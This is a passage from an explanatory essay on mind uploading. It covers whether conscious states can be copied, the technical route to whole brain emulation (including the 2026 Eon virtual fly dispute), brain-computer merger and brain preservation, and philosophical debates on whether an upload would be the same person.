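Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, goes much further and argues that nobody can copy, repeat or upload a conscious state. He tries to prove that each conscious state uniquely determines its history from an earlier one. If that is true, a duplicate can't share your present state, because a machine made it and its history therefore differs from yours. People who believe in copying think two different histories can lead to the same state, so his argument depends entirely on whether he has proved that they can't. Aaronson thinks the known laws of physics are compatible with either answer and only experiments can decide.

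The physicist Roger Penrose claims that the brain does something no computer can do, a view people often confuse with Aaronson's. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a machine *M* judges mathematical statements and never makes a mistake, it can't affirm the statement "*M* will never affirm this statement", because affirming it would make it false. The statement is therefore true, and we can see that it is, although *M* can't affirm it. Penrose infers that human understanding isn't a computation. He proposes that it comes from a new physical process that would make quantum states collapse, which he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff locate in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their structure.

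Aaronson rejects nearly all of this. He argues that it is unfair to compare human mathematicians, who make mistakes, with a machine that never does. Penrose himself can't consistently affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement", though a computer easily could. Microtubules occur in cells throughout the body, and there is no clear evidence that they are sensitive to the effects Penrose needs. Aaronson (2016) explains in *Can computers become conscious?* that Penrose also wants to change quantum mechanics because he thinks the unmodified theory leads to the absurd conclusion that every possible outcome happens in some parallel world. The freebit picture leaves quantum mechanics unchanged. In 2024 Aaronson said that he boards Penrose's train "to Weirdville" but gets off at the first stop, the idea that the no-cloning theorem might limit copying.

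If Penrose is right, no program can fully match human understanding, and uploading to an ordinary computer fails for everyone. His view also gave reason to expect that machines would fall short somewhere in mathematics, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made it difficult to say where. If Aaronson's speculation is right, machines can still surpass us. People could build billions of new minds on computers, but they couldn't make an exact copy of anyone who began life with a biological brain.

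## How a mind might be moved by scanning or by gradual merger

Nobody has yet moved a mind from a brain to a machine, not even from the brain of a worm with 300 neurons, which may not have a mind. Singulatarians propose two ways to do it. In the scanning route, researchers would map a brain in fine detail, destroying it in the process, and run a model built from the map. In the merger route, people would connect their brains to machines and let the artificial part grow until the biological part hardly mattered. If physics permits both routes and chips can support a mind, the remaining obstacles are measurement, money and a lot of neuroscience that nobody has done yet.

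### What the model has to reproduce

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the standard roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail.

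Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. A million words take up about six megabytes, while the human neocortex alone has roughly 164 trillion synapses.

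Simulations of this kind already exist. Martine Rothblatt, a biotech executive, argued in a 2014 book for "mindclones", conscious software versions of particular people. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists them as "available in unconscious formats". Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators too, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

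Researchers disagree seriously about how much detail a model needs. Some think neurons and synapses are enough. Others would add hormones, the supporting cells called glia, or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers can settle the question only by building models of small animals and testing which details are necessary.

### From a living brain to a running model

The work starts while the animal is alive, because a map of the wiring doesn't show how often each neuron fires or how strongly it responds. Electrodes can time each spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends) to the millisecond, but they reach only a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons so that they glow when active. They have watched about a million at a time this way in the mouse cortex, but at two pictures a second, which is too slow to separate the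 spikes.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. In mammals, one obstacle is that brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, the genetic changes are also ruled out. Surgeons have recorded up to about a hundred human neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.

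Another weakness of passive recording is that many different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see which others respond. This also requires genetic changes, so nobody can do it in a living human brain.

The next step kills the animal. Researchers pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to hold the tissue in place, take out the brain, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. The slices have to be that thin because the finest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide.

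Then an electron microscope photographs every slice. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest machines, each with 91 beams, would need about four years of continuous work to image one mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same resolution the twenty machines would take over 9,000 years. Finishing in four years would require 48,000 machines. The images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression could reduce that by a factor of 128, to around 16 exabytes, which a rich institution could afford to store.

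Expansion microscopy is a cheaper method. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, stretching it to sixteen or more times its original length, so that the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also attach dyes to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take one microscope more than 300 years, but the microscope was a standard model and a laboratory could buy many.

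Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if they are 20 nanometres thick, and one tracing mistake can split it in two or join it to a neighbour. People therefore proofread the result, which took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. The whole project took hundreds of scientists six years, according to MIT's McGovern Institute.

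Once the map is finished, researchers have to work out what each cell does with its inputs. This is the least developed step, and I discuss it below using the evidence from flies.

Once the cells have rules to follow, running them is mostly a matter of computing power. The simplest common rule, "leaky integrate-and-fire", treats a neuron as a leaky bucket of electric charge that fires and empties when the charge reaches a threshold. More realistic rules track separate sodium and potassium currents, or divide the cell into several compartments, and can need a hundred times as much calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take one to two terabytes of memory. A single top chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic but held only 288 gigabytes. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1,200 times as much as a mouse brain, which is the amount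 in a large data centre.

Finally, the model needs a real or virtual body to sense with and move. Researchers can then check its behaviour, and whether its neurons fire as the animal's did in recordings they didn't use to build the model. The second check would be very hard for a human upload, because there would be almost no recordings to compare it with. Asking the upload about its childhood would help only if the answers weren't in anything used to train it.

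The gap between mapping and recording is wide, and it grows with the size of the brain:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | All, in several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | around 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Tens of thousands, mostly without single spikes |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands, mostly without single spikes |
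| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent | About a million, without single spikes |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth | About a hundred |

Wiring maps have improved further. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord is the fly's version of a spinal cord, so researchers can now follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that move a leg. Their team has also released early data combining activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva, the pairing emulation needs most. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first full fly brain map, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) describes his plans to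 bring the technique to other parts of biology.

### How much the wiring reveals

Nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, so anyone who wants to emulate one has to infer what most of its cells do from their shape, connections and chemistry. The scanning route depends more on this inference than on any microscope.

Studies of flies give some reason for hope. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from its wiring, simple integrate-and-fire neurons and a guess at which connections excite and which inhibit. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built 50 models of the fly's motion vision with the real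 wiring and trained them to detect movement. The models' activity agreed almost entirely with 26 earlier studies of live flies.

Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford got a less encouraging result when they compared predictions from wiring with recordings of individual cell types in the fly's visual system. Similarly connected cells didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares a connectome model to a pointillist painting, which gives a fair picture from a distance but not when you look at one dot. The maps also leave out electrical synapses, where current passes directly from cell to cell, and they show the connections at a single moment, not how they change as the animal learns.

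The two results are compatible, because a model can reproduce a reflex correctly while getting many of the cells wrong. That may be good enough for studying flies but probably not for uploading, since what distinguishes one person from another presumably lies in the details that an average gets wrong. Lappalainen's model, for example, combines a general template of the circuit with training on a task, so it describes how flies see but not how any individual fly differs from the others.

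### What a map would cost

In 2025 dollars, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain $8.6 trillion, which is more than the US government spends in a year.

With present methods the cost would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and branch in more complicated ways. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the nearby part of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours, which would cost $400 at $10 an hour. (Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex and among the hardest to trace.) The human cortex has 16 billion neurons. If each took 40 hours, proofreading them would cost $6.4 trillion and take 320 million person-years. These figures exclude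 the long axons, some of which run from the cortex to the lower spine.

Other figures are much lower. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of upwards of $1 billion for proofreading a whole mouse brain, or about $14 a neuron. Many neurons are small and simple, especially in the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Software is also improving quickly. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google researchers and their collaborators, increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Still, researchers would have to cut the price to about one cent a neuron just to map a human brain for $1 billion.

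### The fruit fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating banana while a cloud of neurons flickered beside it. The announcement described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", and Human Progress reposted it as *The first multi behavior brain upload*. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Millions of people saw the posts.

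Eon had joined together models that other groups had already published, as the company explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was Shiu's 2024 model, and Shiu now works at Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes as having working eyes and antennae. Every 15 milliseconds the program went through the same loop:

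1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, say, or dust settles on an antenna, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out how that activity spreads.
3. The program reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them set the steering and one sets the forward speed.
4. Controllers in the body model turn those commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

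The controllers produced most of what viewers found lifelike. Programmers had trained them to imitate walking flies, so they could coordinate six legs before anyone attached a brain. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. Andregg's explanation, in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, was that the motor neurons couldn't be traced because nobody had scanned the body. Eon's staff also set by hand how strongly a given neuron affected things like turning speed. The flickering neurons came partly from Lappalainen's vision model, which Eon called somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behavior.

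Some of the harshest critics were people who want uploading to work. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said the company had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body this capable hides the brain's mistakes, since even a random signal would come out looking like fly behaviour. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggested that the video would look much the same if the whole connectome were replaced with a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk.

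Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested something close to this. She and her colleagues connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Turaga told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network attached in this way might do the same. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier virtual fly from his own group that walks and flies without a connectome, using a network trained on recordings of real flies. When the male fly map came out in September, programmers soon had it playing Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Flies have no circuit for Doom, so somebody must have chosen which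 neurons would correspond to which buttons.

Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as was every other model that used real wiring, and the video added little. Shiu was more modest, agreeing that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and saying he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". He also co-wrote the 2025 review, which requires an emulation to behave like the original for the same underlying reasons. Eon's fly walks because of its controllers, so its walking fails that test.

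The critics are right about the word "upload", but the brain model still has value. The good evidence for it comes from the earlier experiment, in which silencing the predicted neurons stopped real flies from extending the proboscis. The video added useful engineering but almost no evidence about whether wiring is enough. A better test would use one of the new maps that include the nerve cord, remove the trained walking controllers, and compare the model's neurons with those of a walking fly.

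The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Nobody yet has a whole mouse connectome. At the speeds above, imaging a whole mouse brain in two years would take forty of the fastest electron microscopes, and the tracing would still have to be done.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects most people to merge with machines gradually rather than be scanned. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud. People would think partly with their neurons and partly with those computers, and the computers' share would keep growing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word "merge" more loosely in a 2017 essay. He thought the merge had already begun with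 phones and social media, and that it might eventually involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

Existing implants are a long way from either vision. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot sews into the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its first three users, all paralysed, controlled a computer cursor at up to 8 bits a second and used the device for about six and a half hours a day. In one user, some threads pulled out of the brain, and engineers adjusted the software to compensate. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes and sits inside a blood vessel, which spares the patient open brain surgery. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to turn a paralysed man's attempted speech into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded,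 announced a research programme, but not yet a device, to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

A link of 8 bits a second is very useful to a patient who can't move or speak, but it is far too slow to move a mind. Even on the very generous assumption that one bit could describe a synapse, sending a description of the neocortex at that rate would take about 650,000 years. A link a million times faster would take eight months. The N1 also has only one electrode for every 84 million neurons, which is more neurons than a whole mouse brain contains. The main problem, though, is that an electrode picks up the firing of nearby cells and doesn't read their synapses at all.

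A faster link also wouldn't move anything by itself. When you connect a new disk to a computer, the old files stay where they were. If a person's cloud connection failed, they would lose what the cloud added and keep the rest. If their brain died, the cloud would keep whatever it had stored, but the memories and habits that had only ever existed in neurons would be gone.

Kurzweil reasonably answers that by then the biological part would be a tiny fraction of the person. Someone who had thought mostly in the cloud for fifty years might hardly miss it. But a small fraction of the processing could still include nearly everything that made the person who they were at the start. The cloud could get information about that part only from what passed through the link, like the language model with the diary. Decades of neural signals would be a far better record than a diary, and the cloud might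 imitate the person superbly, but it would still have to infer anything the brain never sent.

Merger can move a mind only if the machine takes over jobs that the brain used to do. One early step came in 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They modelled how one group of cells drove another, then stimulated the second group in the patterns the model predicted, and the patients did about 35 per cent better on a short-term memory test. The device helped a damaged circuit but didn't replace it. To replace the circuit without losing what it had stored, engineers would need to know its wiring and how each cell behaves, just as they would for scanning, though replacing one region at a time may affect whether the same person survives.

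If Kurzweil's robots existed, they could act as sensors beside every neuron and supply the whole-brain recordings that the scanning route lacks. The more ambitious version of merger would therefore mostly be a better way to scan. Zanichelli and colleagues are pessimistic about recording from every neuron in a mouse, but they mention one speculative exception, "neural dust", a proposed swarm of tiny implanted sensors.

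### Preserving a brain for later

People who expect to die before any of this works can try to have their brains preserved until it does. Cryonicists have been freezing the dead since 1967. Ice crystals tear cells apart, so cryonicists now replace much of the water in the brain with antifreeze chemicals and cool the brain until it turns glassy. The chemicals shrink the tissue, which makes it hard to check under a microscope whether the synapses have survived.

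Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy developed a different approach at the company 21st Century Medicine and published it in 2015. McIntyre then co-founded Nectome, an American startup, to develop it further. The method first uses a fixative to lock the proteins in place within minutes, then adds the antifreeze and cools the brain. Hayworth's foundation awarded 21st Century Medicine prizes for a rabbit brain preserved this way in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after electron microscope images showed well-preserved synapses. Laboratories use the same kind of fixative before they slice a brain for a connectome, so there is good evidence that it keeps the wiring readable.

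Fixation also kills every cell beyond any foreseeable repair. A cryonics customer can hope that future doctors will revive the original brain, however unlikely that is, but a Nectome customer can hope only for a scan. Because the fixative has to reach the brain before the tissue decays, Nectome at first proposed to start the procedure on terminally ill people under anaesthetic, which would have killed them. MIT ended its collaboration with the company in 2018 after the plan became public.

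Either bet can succeed only if four things happen. The procedure must preserve whatever matters, an organisation must look after the brain for decades or centuries, someone must learn to scan and run it, and someone must then be willing to do so. If each had an even chance, the chance of success would be one in sixteen. Supporters reply that this is better than burial, which is true if the price is low and nobody dies early to undergo the procedure.

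A brain can be kept preserved until microscopes are cheaper and tracing software is better, without exabytes of disk to store its data in the meantime. But nobody can ever record its activity. Everything about how its cells behaved would have to be inferred from their structure and chemistry, with help from experiments on other brains. If Currier and Clandinin's cells turn out to be typical, and the missing information isn't in the preserved molecules either, then that information was lost when the person died.

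## Whether the copy would be the same person

Suppose a team scans your brain, destroying it, and then starts a conscious model that remembers your childhood and answers to your name. People who hope to survive by uploading need that model to be you. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) shows why no amount of resemblance can guarantee this. Imagine a twin who matches you molecule for molecule and has exactly your thoughts and feelings. If someone kills you and spares the twin, you still die. You and the twin are qualitatively identical (alike in every respect) but not numerically identical (one and the same thing). A good scan produces a qualitative match, and the fourth premise of the Singulatarian position is that the result would also be numerically the same person.

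In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson compares this premise to the resurrection of the dead. There might be a next world full of people like us, but that wouldn't explain how someone whose body rots in the grave could get there. Likewise, he points out, a computer might be able to support a person even if none of us could become that person. Uploading attracts people largely because it promises an escape from ageing and death. If the upload were a new person with your memories, it might comfort your family, but you wouldn't have escaped either.

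Anyone who has their brain chemically fixed for a later scan is betting that the fourth premise is true. A cryonics patient doesn't have to make that bet, because if they were revived, it would be natural to say that they had woken from a long coma.

### What keeps a person the same

People who think the copy would be the same person and people who doubt it each suspect the other side of an unstated belief in souls. In Hayworth's *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), our grandchildren conclude that we died needlessly because we couldn't accept that we were physical machines. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, argues that hopes of transferring the mind treat it as something separate from matter. Materialism doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who agrees that people are machines can still ask whether a second machine of the same design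 is the same machine.

On the biological account, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal lives. A scan cannot move that animal into a computer. A closely related account ties a person to the brain that sustains their mental life. If surgeons could keep your brain working after removing the rest of your body, it seems you would still be there, which suggests the brain matters more than the organism.

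Psychological accounts of identity require a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions in which later mental states depend on earlier ones. The links only have to overlap, so a woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being ten can still be the same person if she remembers being forty and at forty remembered being ten. If any kind of cause can continue the chain, then a scanner can continue it. On closest-continuer accounts, you are whichever later being continues you best, provided it is close enough.

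Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of matter and energy, a view often called patternism. In *Who am I?* (2002), he argued that the body replaces its molecules within weeks, so only their organisation lasts, like the shape of water rushing past rocks. He exaggerated the turnover, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but much of the rest of a cell is replaced.

He then raised the best objection to his own view. If someone copied his pattern while he slept and told him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body, he "may beg to differ". He concluded that the copy, "Ray 2", wouldn't be him, and that copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him. But he thought this was equivalent to replacing him gradually, which happens naturally to everybody all the time, and he left the dilemma unsolved.

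Mind Matters (2025) reports that in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still doubted that a copy would be you but held that gradual replacement would preserve you. It rightly objects that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly, so identity can't consist in the pattern alone. Kurzweil could add that the pattern has to continue without a break in a single working system, but he would then be relying on the unbroken system to explain what he had said the pattern explains.

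### When the original wakes up

Chalmers imagines that a harmless scan leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it would be odd if destroying BioDave turned DigiDave into Dave.

In Olson's version, if one scan can move Dave into a computer, the same data can be run on two computers, creating two digital people with equally good claims to be him. They can't both be Dave, because they would then be one and the same person, yet one may be playing chess while the other sleeps.

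Defenders of psychological accounts often add that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Olson replies that a harmless scan would then be fatal if it were used to start a copy, because two people would be continuous with you. If Martians were scanning you now and started a copy, you would cease to exist mid-sentence, and someone with your memories would finish the sentence without anyone noticing. A closest-continuer account avoids this by favouring the original body, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on whether that body, perhaps in another country, is still alive.

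Derek Parfit offered another solution in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. People can survive the loss of one brain hemisphere. Suppose surgeons put your two hemispheres into separate bodies and both went on working. You would have been content to survive as either one alone, so surviving as both can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that you would be identical to neither person but would still have what matters in survival. He called this relation R, which is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause. On this view, you could know everything important about an upload without knowing whether it would be you.

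According to Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, a person's consciousness continues in every successor that has at least half of the original psychological structure. After a harmless scan, the person continues as both the biological original and the digital copy, who then grow apart into separate people. Cerullo's chief evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, and who in some tests seem to have two centres of awareness. Carboncopies defends the same theory for a patient who stays awake throughout the scan, against the usual assumption that the stream of consciousness stays in the old brain.

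The theory has clear implications, but no experience could confirm them, because DigiDave would remember Dave's life whether he had continued it or had begun a moment ago. Cerullo also recommends destructive scans because a surviving biological branch would eventually die, but this reasoning works only if that branch's remaining years have no value.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, notes that a novel survives the loss of its manuscript if other copies exist, whereas a painting doesn't survive as a photograph. Uploading sends information, so he argues that it can preserve a person only if people are like novels. He takes no position on whether they are. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses the same distinction, between a type (the novel) and its tokens (the copies), to allow one person to branch as a book can.

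Olson tests such views with a story about two societies that each own a scan of the dead philosopher Wittgenstein. The British want a replica to question, because they don't want to put the real man through any more philosophy. The Austrians want the real man, to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with their scans, so anyone who thinks people are like novels must accept that both would get Wittgenstein. A harder problem for this view is that a copy of a novel loses nothing when someone burns it. If Dave is the type, killing one of his two copies kills nobody, even if that copy objects.

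The accounts give these verdicts on the three procedures, assuming that artificial hardware can support a mind:

| Account | Destructive scan | Scan that leaves the original alive | Gradual replacement of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | You die | You are the original | You survive while the rest of the body lives |
| Same brain | You die | You are the original | You survive if the artificial brain counts as the old one with new parts |
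| Psychological, without branching | You survive | You are neither | You survive |
| Closest continuer | You survive | You are the original | You survive |
| Patternism, taken strictly | You survive | Both have an equal claim | You survive |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues |
| Branching identity | You survive | You survive as both | You survive |

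### Scan-and-copy against gradual replacement

Gradual replacement does best in the table. Chalmers defends it by imagining that engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain surely doesn't kill its owner, and if Dave survives each of the hundred steps, he survives with an entirely artificial brain. If someone objects that he dies along the way, the steps can be shrunk to single neurons, and the objector would have to say that replacing one neuron might kill a person.

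Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive it over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is instant replacement, so the argument that he survives gradual uploading extends to destructive scanning too. Chalmers leans towards accepting this conclusion, but isn't sure.

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene (2016) are sure that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy deserve the same verdict on whether the result is the same person. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, they assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

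1. *Distance.* Imagine that tiny devices settle beside all your neurons, learn what each one does, and take over together when someone flips a switch. This instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in how far the brain's functions jump. They jump 10 to 100 microns from neuron to device, and perhaps several metres from brain to scanned copy. A cut-off anywhere between those distances would be arbitrary. If survival faded with distance instead, two identical brains would contain different amounts of you because they stood in different places.
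2. *Speed.* Instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in its rate. Even a hundred-day procedure would have to replace about 10,000 neurons a second, and a one-day procedure about a million. A cut-off would be just as arbitrary here.

They conclude that people survive both procedures or neither, and they favour both. They add that the tiny jumps in gradual replacement total hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so moving a few metres across a room shouldn't matter. This is a poor argument, because if 50,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre to the next seat, their movements total 25 kilometres but the crowd hasn't gone anywhere.

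A chain of small steps can also lead to a big difference, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute here is whether the two ends of the chain differ at all. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the heap to prove them wrong, but it doesn't show that the ends are the same.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, says what the difference might be. A tree survives when its cells change over many years, but if something replaced them all in an instant there would be a new tree. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later ones. He illustrates it with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as an established one after three units of time:

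| Parts replaced per unit of time | Established parts after ten units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 of 100 |
| 5 | 85 of 100 |
| 10 | 70 of 100 |

If 34 parts were replaced per unit of time, the whole object would be new within three units, before any replacement had become established. Instant replacement also leaves no established parts through which the object could persist. The finished brains may be identical, but they have different histories, and an original statue differs from a perfect replica in its history.

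Weber's argument answers the claim that speed can't matter, but it doesn't show that replacement has to be slow, because nobody knows how long a chip must work in a brain before it counts as established. If a millisecond were enough, replacing the brain in an hour would be slow enough. The argument also assumes that a person lasts only as long as their mental hardware does, which many psychological theorists deny. And Weber has to accept borderline cases in which there is no definite answer to whether somebody survived, though he thinks we already accept such cases for trees and ships.

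Chalmers disagrees with Wiley and Koene mainly about the stream of consciousness. Chalmers thinks that if a person stays conscious throughout a gradual replacement of the brain, with each moment of experience running into the next, that is extremely strong evidence that the person survives. Instant replacement might break the stream. Wiley and Koene answer that nobody has shown that such a stream exists, or that the speed of a procedure could break it when the resulting brain is the same. Dreamless sleep seems to interrupt it every night, and few people regard that as death.

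Wiley and Koene say that gradual replacement and scanning are equivalent, while Chalmers says that gradual replacement is safer for somebody who doesn't know which theory is true. Suppose you give a 50 per cent chance to surviving both, 30 per cent to surviving only gradual replacement, and 20 per cent to surviving neither. Your chance of survival is then 80 per cent with gradual replacement and 50 per cent with a scan. Wiley and Koene's argument might reasonably lower the 30 per cent, but gradual replacement still gives you a better chance unless that figure falls to zero.

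Chalmers allows that there may be no deep fact about survival. In that case, a person who wakes up in the morning has only physical and psychological links to the one who went to bed, and an upload would have most of the same links to the original person. Uploading would then be nearly as good as ordinary survival, though ordinary survival would be less than most people imagine.

Goldwater denies that the safer route, gradual replacement, is uploading at all, just as replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one by one isn't faxing it. Weber calls this a dispute about words, but the distinction matters in practice because gradual replacement leaves you with one artificial brain in one place. To keep a backup, travel as data or move to a new machine after an accident, you would have to make a copy, and you would again face the question of whether the copy would be you. The technology for gradual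 replacement may also arrive much later than scanning, so a dying person might not have that option.

### Backups, Mars and the hospital room

Aaronson asks what people would do if copying worked. A climber makes a backup before a dangerous trip so that she can be restored if she falls. If she comes home safely, the backup is an expensive nuisance, and he asks whether deleting it would be murder, suicide or neither. A traveller "faxes" himself to Mars, where a machine builds a matching body, and someone must decide whether to shoot the original painlessly or let him live. If the original is to live, the traveller might expect beforehand a 50 per cent chance of waking up on Earth. Ordering a thousand copies on Mars would then seem to raise his chance of waking up there to 1,000 in 1,001. On the biological account, the extra copies make no difference, because he always wakes up on Earth.

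Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. You lie anaesthetised in a white, windowless hospital room while an experimenter flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each one in an identical white room; if it lands tails, she wakes only you. When you wake up in a white room, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Many people say 50 per cent, because the coin was fair. Others say 1,000 in 1,001, because heads puts a thousand people in your position and tails only one.

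In the second version, heads still produces a thousand copies, but 999 of them wake in blue rooms and one in a white room. Tails again leaves one person in a white room. If you think heads and tails are equally likely before you see the colour of the walls, Bayes' rule tells you how to revise that when you see white. After heads, the chance of waking in the white room is 1 in 1,000, and after tails it is certain:

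P(heads | white) = (½ × 1/1,000) ÷ (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1) = 1/1,001

You should therefore be almost certain that the coin landed tails, although it was fair and all you have seen is a white wall. People who answered 1,000 in 1,001 in the first version start here with odds of 1,000 to 1 for heads. Seeing a white wall divides those odds by 1,000, so they end at 50 per cent. Each way of reasoning gives a strange answer to one version, and Aaronson, following Bostrom, says that answering 50 per cent to both seems inconsistent.

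The calculation assumes that, after heads, you were equally likely to be any of the thousand. Someone who thinks that only one of them could be you, and that this one was always going to get the white room, can reject this assumption and answer 50 per cent in the second version. The answer therefore depends partly on a theory of personal identity.

One might reply that each copy is a program and will bet however its code makes it bet. Aaronson finds this useless to the person in the room, who wants to know what to expect and gets a circular answer. He concludes that calling the mind a program leads to these problems instead of avoiding them.

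The puzzles would disappear if nobody could copy a mind, but he warns against treating that as evidence that nobody can. He writes that the universe has shown no tendency to "cater to human philosophical prejudices". The puzzles are a good reason to find out whether copying is possible, because people would have to answer them before deciding whether to be scanned.

### If nobody survives the move

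If the fourth premise is false for scans and nobody ever develops gradual replacement, civilisation could still move to artificial hardware, but everyone who entered a destructive scanner would die. The uploads would keep our languages, laws, friendships and unfinished work, and a historian might see no break.

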